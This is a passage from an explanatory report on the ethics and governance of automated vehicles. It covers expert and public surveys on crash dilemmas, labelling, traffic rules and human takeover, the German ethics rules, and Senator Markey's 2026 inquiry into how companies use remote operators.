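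The interviewers also asked where the experts' own moral views came from. Eleven mentioned their upbringing, often their parents or religion, and only one described a structured approach to ethics. When asked whether their own views would be a suitable guide for programming how a vehicle responds in a crash, two said yes, four were unsure and eight said no. Participant 9, who programs automated vehicles, would refuse to program a response to a dilemma unless given clear guidelines.

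Milford and colleagues conclude that the experts' moral frameworks are poorly developed. That may be unfair to some of them, because few people can state a moral theory on request, and declining to impose your own values on other people's cars is a defensible moral position.

Seventeen of the 24 participants saw a need for an ethical framework, but they disagreed about its form. Six favoured government regulation, and another six favoured a mixture of government rules and industry standards. Participant 10 thought some companies would ignore anything short of a law. Participant 22 preferred directives, because a law might be out of date by the time parliament had changed it.

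### Asking the public

The main difficulty with using public opinion as a guide is that people approve of vehicles that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but prefer not to ride in them (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, "The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles", 2016). A rule requiring such sacrifices could therefore put off buyers. If automated vehicles are safer overall, the lost sales might lead to more deaths than the rule prevents.

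A more recent survey of 460 people (Sui, 2023) suggests that people apply different principles to different cases. According to Milford and colleagues, respondents were reluctant to sacrifice themselves for five others when they were in the vehicle, but favoured saving the larger number when only pedestrians were at risk. Some of the experts who wanted to minimise deaths might make the same exception for themselves. The interviewers did not test this, as neither scenario had the expert as a passenger.

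The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened to anyone in 2016, collected far more answers. Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. Visitors tended to favour saving more lives, as did many of the Basel experts. Visitors also preferred to spare children, but the main reasons that the Basel team identified include no similar preference.

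Critics have objected to both the method and its use in policy. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin replied in *Nature* in 2019 that the experiment was "no basis for policymaking". Elger objects that large surveys of the public often capture "unreasoned intuitions" and leave out the people who design the decision rules. The website also forced visitors to choose between two outcomes, and showing them details such as age may have suggested that those details ought to matter.

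The Basel interviews avoided some of these problems by starting with a scenario involving two anonymous pedestrians and asking participants for their reasons. But the interviewers soon introduced age and pregnancy themselves, and Participant 18 admitted not having thought enough about the trade-offs. The project began with the hypothesis that experts reason differently from the public, but it included no interviews with members of the public.

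### What the German rules allow

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to develop ethical guidelines. Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge as chair, several law professors, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission produced 20 rules. According to *Bearing the weight*, German lawmakers later drew on these rules when they amended the Road Traffic Act.

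The Commission says vehicles should first try to avoid dilemmas by driving defensively and, if necessary, operating only where the traffic is manageable. If harm is unavoidable, rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. In rule 8, the Commission says that choosing between one human life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program it in a way that is ethically beyond question.

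Rule 8 is also a partial answer to Participant 25, who wanted machines to have the same freedom as drivers to save themselves. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save another in an emergency acts unlawfully, but may not be culpable. A court decides this afterwards, based on the circumstances, and the Commission says that such a judgement cannot readily be turned into an instruction written in advance.

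Rule 9 has four parts:

- It strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It prohibits offsetting victims against one another.
- It says that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable.
- It says that those who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

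The second and third parts seem to conflict, but the Commission reconciles them by comparing the programming to compulsory vaccination. Vaccination harms a few people but reduces the risk to everyone, and nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed. A program that reduces every road user's risk equally is in the interest of even the people it eventually harms, because it had lowered their risk too. Equal reduction is hard to achieve, however. For example, a vehicle that always steers away from groups shifts some risk onto people who usually walk alone.

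Milford and colleagues overstate the conflict when they cite rule 2 to say that the experts who wanted to minimise deaths were directly opposed to the German position. Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals above other utilitarian considerations, but it is mainly about when the state may license automated vehicles. The ban on offsetting victims is in rule 9, which also permits reducing injuries in general.

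In the Basel blind-bend scenario, both pedestrians are already in danger. If the interviewer adds a third person to one side, the scenario resembles a case on which the Commission could not agree, in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how to save as many as possible. The Commission's report says that it may be reasonable to choose the action that would kill the fewest people, and recommends further study.

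The boulder case is easier to decide because the pedestrian on the pavement is not involved, so the Commission would not let the vehicle swerve into them, even though it would not impose a general duty on passengers to sacrifice themselves for others. The eight experts who sided with the pedestrian because the passenger had accepted the risk reached the same answer. The three who put the passenger first reached the opposite one. Five would consider a person's character, which would conflict with the ban on using personal features.

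## Where do experts and the public disagree about rules, labelling and human control?

Experts as a group disagree with the public on everyday questions, such as whether an automated vehicle should carry a label or obey every traffic rule. In surveys from 2021 and 2022, most people in the UK and the US wanted automated vehicles to be recognisable, to follow traffic rules strictly and to let a person take over. Experts were more willing to trust the vehicle's decisions, and few of them thought that introducing automated vehicles should depend on majority support.

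### Eighty experts and two publics

In *Driverless Futures?* (2022), Tennant, Stares and colleagues asked three groups many of the same questions. They surveyed 4,860 people in the UK in October and November 2021, and 1,890 in the US in February and March 2022. Between the two surveys, 80 people they call experts answered a shorter version.

"Expert" is a loose term here. The team invited 48 of the 80 experts directly and found the other 32 through two Reddit groups. Thirty-seven, whom the team calls technical experts, helped to develop the technology in companies or in research. The rest included social scientists and specialists in regulation, but about a quarter of the 80 were only interested observers. Seven people stopped after the core questions, so most of the expert figures come from 73 people or slightly more.

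The public samples came from online panels. In their UK report, Tennant and colleagues say they set quotas for age and gender and weighted the results, but they warn against simply generalising from them to the whole population.

A bigger problem is that the experts differed from the public in ways that have little to do with expertise. Almost 90% were men, and they were more optimistic about technology, averaging 3.66 on a five-point scale, against 2.34 for the UK public and 2.85 for the US public. The most optimistic tenth of men in the public samples scored about the same as the experts and felt much as they did about riding in automated vehicles or sharing the road with them. Some of the gap between experts and the public may therefore be due to the experts' enthusiasm for technology.

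Enthusiasm for the technology doesn't fully explain the disagreement between experts and the public. Members of the UK public who liked the technology were more likely than others to demand a very high standard of safety, yet the experts on average chose a lower standard than the public. Tennant and colleagues suggest that experts may fear a high standard would delay deployment. In earlier interviews, some experts told the team that even a small gain in safety would justify using the technology.

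The main contrasts are below, as the percentage of each group who agreed with a statement.

| Statement | Experts | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road users must be able to tell when a vehicle is driving itself | 46 | 86 | 78 |
| Automated vehicles should come in only with clear majority public support | 12 (technical experts) | 66 or 76 | 70 |
| The technology companies should regulate them | 11 | 41 | 51 |
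| They should keep to the formal rules of the road in all situations | 36 | 70 or 80 | 67 |
| They should be allowed to break the formal rules in some situations | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| After a collision, occupants should have the same duties as drivers | 30 | 71 | 65 |
| After a collision, occupants should be free to leave | 30 | 12 | 14 |
| Companies must always be able to explain what their vehicles did | 75 | 91 | 89 |
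| A regulator should be able to ban all vehicles of the same type while it investigates | 42 | 69 | 56 |

Two UK figures appear in two versions because the reports are inconsistent. The expert report gives 80% for strict rule-following in its summary and 70% in its body. It gives 76% for majority support, where the UK report gives 66%. The figure for whether some road casualties are inevitable also varies, from 77% in one place to 67% in another. All three differences are exactly ten points, so they look like copying errors. The UK report covers the British results more fully and repeatedly gives 66% for majority support, so the lower figure is probably right there, and perhaps for the other two items. Stilgoe's archived *Driverless Futures* data should settle the discrepancies.

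The reported figures on labelling also contain errors. The expert report puts US support at 78% in its summary but at "over 80%" in its body. The UK report gives the share of experts who reject labelling as 61%, which can't be true if 46% support it. None of these errors reverses a contrast between experts and the public. The small number of experts doesn't either. If the 80 were a random sample, the true level of support could be anywhere from about 35% to 57%, still far below the public figures.

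### Why label a vehicle?

The experts chose from fixed answers, so the survey doesn't show why so many opposed a label. They may have worried that people would exploit it. Clear majorities of the experts expected pedestrians to walk in front of vehicles that drive cautiously, and human drivers to cut in on them. A label would show people which vehicles they could safely do this to. But the British public also expected drivers, and to a lesser extent pedestrians, to take advantage of these vehicles, and still wanted the label.

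Experts may also have thought a label was unnecessary. Most of them said pedestrians should not have to change how they cross the road, and if an automated vehicle behaves like a competent driver, it shouldn't matter to a pedestrian whether an approaching vehicle is automated.

Labelling automated vehicles may matter to pedestrians who look for a nod or a wave from the driver. Asked about zebra crossings, 51% of UK respondents expected pedestrians to want to communicate with an automated vehicle as they do with drivers, and only 22% thought pedestrians wouldn't mind being unable to. A label would at least tell pedestrians not to wait for a driver's signal, which seems a good reason to have one, provided they notice it in time.

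Tennant and colleagues see a tension between the public's support for labels and its view that automated vehicles should follow the same rules as everyone else, which 86% in each country endorsed. But learner drivers in Britain already display L-plates while following the same Highway Code as other drivers. It is harder to decide what the label should mean when a remote operator is driving, because the vehicle then has nobody in the driver's seat but is not driving itself.

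### Rules for people and rules for machines

The British public allows human drivers more freedom than automated vehicles. Forty-two per cent agreed that human drivers sometimes need to break the rules, but only 17% would let an automated vehicle do so. Seventy-seven per cent said drivers sometimes have to use common sense instead of just following the Highway Code.

This apparent double standard is consistent if people are allowed to depart from the rules because they have judgement and the machine has none. Most of the public thought that automated vehicles would be limited by a lack of human common sense (60% in the UK and 53% in the US), but only 31% of the experts agreed. Much of the dispute about rules may therefore be about what the vehicles can do, and could narrow if they handle unusual situations well.

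Some of it would remain, because rules also let other people predict what a vehicle will do. In each country, two-thirds of the public rejected letting automated vehicles drive much closer to other vehicles if they can react faster than people, compared with 37% of experts. A faster reaction may make a small gap safe, but the driver in front cannot tell how quickly the car close behind can brake.

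If enough automated vehicles kept strictly to the rules, 72% of the public in the UK and 65% in the US would expect human drivers to do the same. Among experts, 55% agreed and 24% disagreed. Only 5% of the public in the UK and 8% in the US disagreed. In the team's earlier interviews, some experts argued forcefully that automated vehicles should not impose changes on anyone else.

### Who decides, and who answers for a crash?

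The experts mostly wanted an outside regulator, though they opposed requiring majority public support. Seventy-seven per cent of them rejected regulation by the technology companies, compared with 30% of the UK public and 25% of the US public.

Of the British respondents who agreed that companies should regulate automated vehicles, 73% also wanted national governments to do so and 89% wanted international standards. These respondents seem to have wanted companies involved because companies understand the technology, not so that they could supervise themselves.

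In the UK, 73% of respondents said national governments should regulate automated vehicles, but only 43% had medium or high confidence in governments to make the decisions. Slightly more, 51%, had that level of confidence in companies. Only 26% had it in the public, although two-thirds of the same sample wanted public support to be a condition.

That condition would also be hard to apply, because the level of support depends on the question. In the UK, 52% said "definitely yes" or "maybe yes" when asked whether the technology should be developed, but 24% said they would be comfortable riding in an automated vehicle. A government and its opponents could therefore cite different questions to disagree about whether a majority supports the technology.

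One of the widest gaps concerned responsibility after a collision. About two-thirds of the technical experts rejected the idea that occupants should have a driver's duties, while 71% of the UK public and 65% of the US public accepted it. The experts' position fits a vehicle that does all the driving, since a passenger who was reading has no more control over a crash than a passenger on a bus. But a driver's duties after a collision can include stopping and giving details to others, and the public may not want everyone to walk away from an injured cyclist. One UK respondent wrote that someone had to take responsibility, though in a driverless taxi that could not be someone in the driver's seat.

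Most experts (88%) and most of the public (92% in the UK and 90% in the US) agreed that investigators must have the vehicle's data. Most experts also wanted companies to be able to explain what their vehicles did, though some technologists had argued in interviews that full explanations would be unnecessary if the vehicles were safe enough.

### Should someone in the vehicle be able to take over?

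The team asked about human control through four statements, and respondents said how far they agreed with each:

- Automated vehicles should always drive themselves, without needing or allowing a human driver to intervene.
- If I were riding in one, I would want to be able to take over if I felt I could handle the situation more safely.
- I worry that riders could not react quickly enough if asked to take control of a moving vehicle.
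- I would be glad to let the vehicle drive so that I could make better use of the time.

Non-drivers in the UK survey saw a different version of the second statement, about having a human driver on board who could take control if necessary. Agreement was almost the same for both versions, at 81% of drivers and 79% of non-drivers. Only about 19% of the whole UK sample agreed with the first statement, that vehicles should always drive themselves.

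Most technical experts doubted that having a person take over would make driving safer. Non-technical experts answered more like the public, which suggests that working on the technology affects people's views, as well as their enthusiasm for it. Tennant and colleagues think the technical experts may have been thinking of research on the dangers of Level 3 automation, which relies on a person to take over. The experts were also more worried than the public about slow reactions, and more willing to let the car drive while they did something else.

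The British public shared the worry to some extent, with 69% fearing that riders could not react quickly enough. Yet about 80% wanted someone who could take over. These answers are compatible, because a rider who has been watching the road and decides to take over is better prepared than one who is reading when suddenly asked to do so. Still, the public may be overestimating how often riders would be watching, or how often they would be right to think they could do better than the system.

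All four statements concern people inside the vehicle, so the answers do not settle what authority a remote operator should have. People who want to take over personally may not be reassured by a remote operator, while those who only want a competent human to be available might prefer a trained operator to a drowsy passenger. The technical experts' doubts also don't apply directly to remote operators, who might be more alert than passengers but would see the road through cameras and depend on a network. Nor do the statements distinguish between the powers a person could have. A rider who wants control might be satisfied with a button that stops the vehicle, which requires no driving skill.

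The surveys are also old. The team collected the answers before driverless taxis were common in several US cities, so the results don't show the views of people who now live alongside these vehicles. In the UK, comparable surveys go back to 2015. Comfort with automated vehicles rose slightly between 2016 and 2018/19, then fell by 2021. Tennant and colleagues doubt that discomfort will disappear as people learn more about the technology, which they say companies often expect. The fall in comfort during a period of growing publicity gives their view some support. But reading about a vehicle is different from riding in one every week, and the surveys did not test how regular riding affects people's views.

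### A cyclist and a double yellow line

People might want different things from a vehicle in a particular case than they do in general. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, published in December 2025, a team at Delft University of Technology asked 18 experts about one case. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the US, four in the UK and one in Israel. Twelve were academics, six worked in industry, and none was a regulator.

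The team's July 2025 preprint describes the full scenario. An automated vehicle is taking a passenger to an important meeting 20 minutes away when it catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing into the opposite lane for safety reasons, and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty for now. Following the cyclist all the way would double the remaining time to 40 minutes.

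The interviewer first asked the experts what they thought would happen, and why. Those who expected the vehicle to stay behind mostly said that its programming would keep it from crossing the line, or that passing would be dangerous. Five said the human would take control and overtake, usually to avoid being late. If they are right, passengers would sometimes take over to save time rather than for safety, which is not why the British public asked for that power.

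Some experts said what the vehicle *should* do without being directly asked. Only one, the only specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, even if it had to cross the line. They argued that a car following closely can make a cyclist anxious, that a queue of frustrated drivers creates new risks, and that unsteady traffic increases emissions. One UK expert saw no conflict with the law, because drivers there may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist going below 10 miles per hour, so the experts were not all judging the same degree of rule-breaking.

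The team then asked them to rank the interests of three people. One expert refused, saying that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter, not a trade-off between preferences. The other 17 ranked them as follows:

| Whose interest | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyclist, who wants a safe gap | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| The policymaker, who put the lines there for public safety | 5 | 5 | 7 |
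| The passenger, who wants to arrive on time | 0 | 7 | 10 |

People who put the cyclist first mostly said cyclists are unprotected. Those who chose the policymaker said that rules keep the road safe and predictable for everyone, or that policymakers represent the public interest.

The experts were weighing the cyclist's safety against the passenger's punctuality, so their ranking doesn't show that they value cyclists' lives above passengers' lives. One consultant who put the cyclist first had said earlier in the interview that a vehicle should prioritise protecting its occupants when a situation is uncertain. The ranking might be different if the passenger were on the way to hospital, or if both people were in danger, as in the crash scenarios that divided the Basel experts.

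The ranking also leaves open whether to overtake, because the vehicle can give the cyclist a safe gap either by staying behind or by passing with plenty of room. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind, and another cited it as a reason to pass.

The Delft team derived three guidelines from the interviews. First, the safety of the most vulnerable road users takes priority. Second, a vehicle should obey the law by default, but may depart from it in a limited way if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, for example by causing confusion or indirect risks. It may do so only if safety "can be fully maintained". Third, any departure should serve the public good, not just the convenience of the people on board.

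The second guideline seems stricter than the view of the experts who wanted the vehicle to overtake. The lines are there for safety and no safe passing zone is in sight, so a vehicle could rarely confirm that safety was fully maintained. An empty lane could fill within seconds, so the vehicle would need to detect traffic far enough ahead to complete the pass. If it could, the case for crossing the line would be much stronger.

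The third guideline is hard to apply because the same manoeuvre gets the passenger to the meeting, relieves the cyclist and clears the queue behind. A fleet company could describe almost any time-saving departure from the rules as good for traffic. It would be easier to check whether the vehicle still crosses the line when it is empty and has no deadline.

One Delft expert said that vehicles should adapt to local custom, because Dutch cyclists usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, whereas Californians might consider that improper or even immoral. Another wanted vehicles to obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers don't, but thought that matching the actual speed of traffic could be safer than keeping strictly to the limit.

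These interviews show how experts reason about breaking a rule, but 18 people are too few to show how common each view is. The interviews are consistent with the larger survey, in which 57% of experts would let a vehicle break the rules in some situations. The public might be more willing to let a vehicle cross the line to pass the cyclist than its general answers suggest, since so many people accept that good driving takes common sense. A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take the wheel, so it must stay behind the cyclist, cross the line without human input, or contact a remote operator.

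## How much authority do companies give their remote operators today?

Six US companies told Senator Ed Markey in early 2026 that their remote operators could only advise a vehicle. A seventh, Tesla, said its operators could also drive the vehicle, at up to 10 mph, when everything else had failed. None of the seven would disclose how often its vehicles need help.

On 3 February 2026, Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent each of the companies a letter with 14 questions about what its remote operators may do, where they work and how often they intervene (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). At a committee hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its operators "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026).

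The companies sent their written replies between 17 February and 26 March. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Markey published all seven replies in one file, as several companies had noted he might. The letters are therefore better evidence of what each company will publicly commit to than of what its staff do in practice.

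### What the seven companies allow

All seven companies withheld their intervention rates and copies of their internal policies. The last column of the table lists what else was missing from each letter.

| Company | What remote operators may do | Speed limit | Who can refuse | Where they work | Vehicles per operator | Also not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No remote driving | The vehicle's system | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | Staff numbers, network delay, incidents |
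| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | No remote driving | The system, which can also adjust or delay | Michigan | Not given | Staff numbers, incidents |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, direct the vehicle to move or stop | No remote driving | The system | Nevada | Not given | Staff numbers, network delay |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No remote driving | The system | US, sites not named | Not given | Staff numbers, incidents |
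| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the vehicle, drive it | 10 mph | The system can refuse remote driving; unclear for a change of path | Texas and California | Not given | Staff numbers, network delay, incidents |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths; in rare cases, prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward | 2 mph for the prompt | The system can refuse a suggestion; unclear for the prompt | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | About 43, averaged over the fleet | Incidents |
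| Zoox | Assess a scene, suggest a path | No remote driving | The system | US, sites not named | Not given | Staff numbers, network delay, incidents |

Companies seem to agree more about who has final authority than they did in 2018 and 2019, when Martinho and colleagues found differences between them. Zoox did not specify then whose decision would prevail, but it now says that its system "maintains final control over the robotaxi's trajectory".

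The companies mean different things by advice. May Mobility's vehicles propose a driving choice that may take them outside their pre-approved behaviour, and a remote operator approves it. A Motional operator can replace the vehicle's plan, for example by requesting two successive lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Near an emergency scene, the operator may also direct the vehicle to stop. Motional is the only company to mention such an instruction, and it doesn't say whether the system could override it.

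The companies also differ in how they monitor vehicles. Zoox's operators monitor the fleet but play no part in a vehicle's decisions until it requests help. Waymo's operators do not monitor vehicles between requests.

Aurora rules out remote driving mainly for security reasons. Its lorries are designed not to accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor an attacker can drive one from a distance. But an attacker who got into an operator's account might still send false information, which the lorry's system would have to reject.

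Waymo and Zoox give network delay as a reason for limiting operators to advice. An operator who only advises does not have to react in time to prevent a collision, so a slow connection matters less. Nuro wants several independent layers of protection, so that the vehicle can override a remote operator's mistake. Motional says remote help resolves uncertainty and makes the service more predictable. It also uses operator-reviewed paths as training data to reduce the need for help. May Mobility stresses that its operators have no access to the controls, but does not explain why it chose that design.

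### How a Waymo vehicle gets help

Waymo describes the process in most detail, both in its letter and in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public post from the same day. A request goes through these steps:

1. The vehicle meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this as a precaution, even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to a free operator who has passed a test for that type of request.
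3. The vehicle's system continues to drive and make decisions. Waymo says that the system resolves the vast majority of requests before an operator replies.
4. If the request is still open, the operator answers it. Simple tasks include checking whether the car is occupied or dirty. A harder one is suggesting a path around an obstacle. The average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds".
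5. The system compares the reply with its surroundings, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The operator goes back into a pool to wait for a request from any vehicle.

In a video example from Waymo, an operator suggested a path, but the vehicle waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. When the road was clear, the vehicle backed up to make room. The operator then proposed rejoining the road, and the vehicle did so.

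The vehicle's power to refuse works best in cases like the cyclist's, where its sensors can detect the danger independently. A wrong answer to a factual question is harder to catch, since the vehicle may have requested the answer because its own system couldn't determine it. According to the NTSB, the federal crash investigator, a Waymo vehicle in Austin prompted an operator in January 2026 to say whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The operator wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus.

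*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, cites this case to question the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The case counts against any such general assurance. The report attributes the assurance to all seven companies, but Tesla's letter contains no such statement. Markey also asks whether the operator had a US driving licence. According to the NTSB, the operator was in Michigan, so overseas staffing is an unlikely explanation.

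Markey compared remote operators to aircraft dispatchers, whose profession is regulated. Waymo objected that dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas its operators answer one request and move on. This difference in workload doesn't settle whether regulation is needed, because a wrong answer that takes seconds to give can still endanger a child.

A more senior Waymo group in the US, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, police and towing. If a vehicle has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, the team can also prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has done this outside training.

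Waymo does not count the 2 mph tool as remote driving. Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, the tool would be assistance if the prompt goes through the vehicle's planning software, and driving if it goes straight to the steering and throttle. Waymo does not say in its letter which route the prompt takes. The company says that TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited its remote operations in 2025 and considered whether they amounted to assistance or driving. The auditors confirmed that Waymo followed AVSC's guidance on remote assistance, but Waymo does not say whether they examined the tool.

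### Tesla's last resort

Tesla's reply to Markey showed that remote operators sometimes directly control steering, braking or acceleration, contrary to what he had assumed in his letters.

A Tesla operator can connect to a vehicle only when software assigns them to it, after a rider or the vehicle's system requests help. The operator can speak to the rider over an audio link. If the system made the request, the operator may advise the system or change the vehicle's path. The operator can also send commands to nudge the vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock the doors, restart systems, or change the destination.

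In its letter, Tesla says it allows remote driving only "after all other available intervention actions have been exhausted". The vehicle must be moving at no more than 2 mph when the operator takes over, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says that direct input can begin only when the vehicle is stationary. The automated driving system must also grant access, and Tesla's software checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before accepting commands. The operator can then drive at up to 10 mph.

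Tesla says remote driving lets an operator quickly move a vehicle out of a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or staff member to reach it. This is a good reason to allow it when a taxi is blocking a junction or an ambulance. The 10 mph cap limits how hard the car can hit anything, but a car at that speed can still badly injure a pedestrian. Tesla also says the scope and duration of remote driving are limited, but does not say how far an operator may drive.

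A Tesla operator has limited authority because the system has to grant access. This should make it harder for an attacker to take control of a moving car, but it may also leave the operator powerless if that system is at fault. Tesla does not say whether the system can still brake against the operator's wishes after granting access.

All this applies to Austin, where Tesla has run what it calls a fully autonomous service since June 2025. Its California taxis have a human driver. In its February filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Tesla (2026) said that its remote operators in the Bay Area provide extra backup for the Austin service, and it said the same in its letter to Markey. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, instead described remote operators as a further layer of human involvement on top of the California drivers.

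It is less clear how many people supervise the Austin cars in other ways. In January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the cars were running without a safety monitor on board. According to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Tesla appeared to have staff following the taxis in other cars instead.

### Remote driving as routine

Some fleets may rely on remote driving more than Tesla says it does. Waymo told Markey that some Chinese companies use remote driving. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's approach, names Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide. Waymo competes with such companies, so its claim needs independent support.

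Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress, a website that is enthusiastic about Waymo. That ratio would suit either operators who have to be ready to drive or operators who only watch closely, so it does not show how much remote driving Apollo Go's staff do.

The German company Vay has built its business on remote driving. In January 2024 it launched a service in Las Vegas in which a remote driver brings a hired car to a customer, who then gets in and drives it. The remote driver has full authority during the delivery because no automated driving system controls the car.

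### Seventy operators for 3,000 vehicles

Waymo said in its letter that it has about 70 operators on duty and more than 3,000 vehicles, figures that Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) and others have reported. About half of Waymo's operators are in the Philippines, where they work through outside contractors under Waymo's supervision. No other company in Markey's inquiry uses overseas operators.

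The average of about 43 vehicles per operator overstates how many vehicles each operator supports at once, because some of the fleet will be charging or under repair. Waymo keeps its official operator-to-vehicle ratio confidential.

Human Progress argues that 70 people could not cover 3,000 vehicles unless the vehicles handled most situations by themselves. Waymo's other figures allow a rough check. Seventy operators working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, while Waymo's vehicles make more than 400,000 paid trips and drive more than 4 million miles. That leaves at most about 106 seconds of operator time per trip, or 11 seconds per mile. A car travelling at 20 mph takes three minutes to cover a mile, so remote operators cannot be driving these cars, or even watching them, most of the time.

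But vehicles could still request help often. Waymo says that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. If each took ten seconds and nobody was ever idle, the staff could handle about one request per mile. Staff are sometimes idle, so the actual number must be lower, but the staffing figures do not show how much lower, or how many requests vehicles resolve before anyone replies.

Zoox gives no staffing figures, but it says that when its operators are too busy, it calls in more of them, transfers requests to another centre, or reduces the number of taxis available. The number of operators can therefore limit how many taxis Zoox runs at a given moment.

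Working conditions, training and licence requirements also vary. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains its operators for about 60 days. Tesla, whose operators may have to drive, requires them to have held a US driving licence for at least three years. Companies that allow operators only to give advice generally require a licence too. Waymo accepts a Philippine licence from its staff in the Philippines.

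### Why companies keep intervention rates secret

Markey asked how many times remote operators helped per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. The companies gave several reasons for not answering:

- **Tesla** said that some of Markey's questions would require it to reveal trade secrets that were fundamental to its competitive position.
- **Waymo** said that competitors could learn about its engineering progress and plans for expansion. It also said that the raw number of requests was not important, because vehicles resolve most of them without help.
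- **May Mobility** called the figures proprietary. It added that its technology was changing quickly and that companies do not measure help in the same way, so comparisons could mislead.
- **Nuro** said that publishing the details Markey wanted could compromise security, privacy or proprietary information.
- **Aurora** said only that the frequency varied and that it was confident in its approach.

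Motional and Zoox did not disclose their rates of remote interactions and gave no specific reason for leaving them out. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This suggests that its vehicles have become better at getting around obstacles, but it doesn't show that they need less help overall, because Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions.

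May Mobility is right that the raw numbers could mislead, because a vehicle that requests help as a precaution would look worse than one that requests it only when stuck. In an example from Markey's letter, a former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The operator and the company may have been counting different things.

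This argument supports a common definition but does little to justify secrecy. Markey's question about how often help changed the vehicle's plan would already have excluded many precautionary requests. The trade-secret defence is more plausible for figures broken down by city and time of day, which Waymo collects, than for a single yearly average. An average could reveal something about a company's costs, but rivals would learn little from it about how to build a better vehicle.

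Markey's office argues that the public needs these figures to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. It finds Tesla's silence especially worrying because Tesla's remote operators can drive the vehicles, and because the company uses the name "Full Self-Driving" for a system that a human must constantly supervise. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies keep quiet because the figures would show "how not-capable these systems really are", as Futurism reported. But a company whose vehicles rarely needed help might also withhold the figures to hide its costs from competitors.

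Vehicles that often need remote help can still be safe. Waymo says its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas over 127 million miles. Those miles include whatever help its operators gave, so a high intervention rate would not refute the claim. It would, however, show how much the service relies on having operators available, which matters in a power cut or network failure, when many vehicles may need help at once.

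If Philip Koopman is right that a single input can make somebody a driver, even a very low intervention rate would not be enough to determine who is driving. The investigation of Waymo's school-bus incidents might reveal more about the company's remote operation, but in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Regulators already receive some of this information. Waymo and Zoox must report to the California commission when a vehicle is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote intervention, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Tesla does not have to, because its California service uses human drivers. Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) reported that Tesla also objected to providing more information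 in California about the role of remote operators, again arguing that this would reveal trade secrets.

### Since the letters

Some companies gave Markey's staff more details in March 2026, mostly about network delay. May Mobility reported a worst delay of 500 milliseconds, and Zoox reported 333. Motional said data took 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to the operator and 80 to travel back. Aurora and Tesla still gave no figures.

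On 31 March, Markey published his report and asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to investigate. He also said he would introduce a bill on where remote operators work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

On 4 September 2026, a commissioner at the California Public Utilities Commission issued a proposed decision on new rules for automated passenger services, *Track 1A Decision* (2026). Companies and other parties may comment on it.

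## How well can a person advise or drive a vehicle from a distance?

Experiments suggest that experienced remote operators like giving a vehicle instructions, but they don't suggest that this is safer than driving it by video. The incident records are more worrying. Tesla's remote operators have driven cars into a fence, a barricade and a tree stump, all at under 10 mph. A Waymo operator answered a yes-or-no question wrongly, and the car passed a school bus that was loading children. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's operators couldn't keep up with requests, and some cars waited at dark traffic lights.

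### What a remote operator can't see, feel or know

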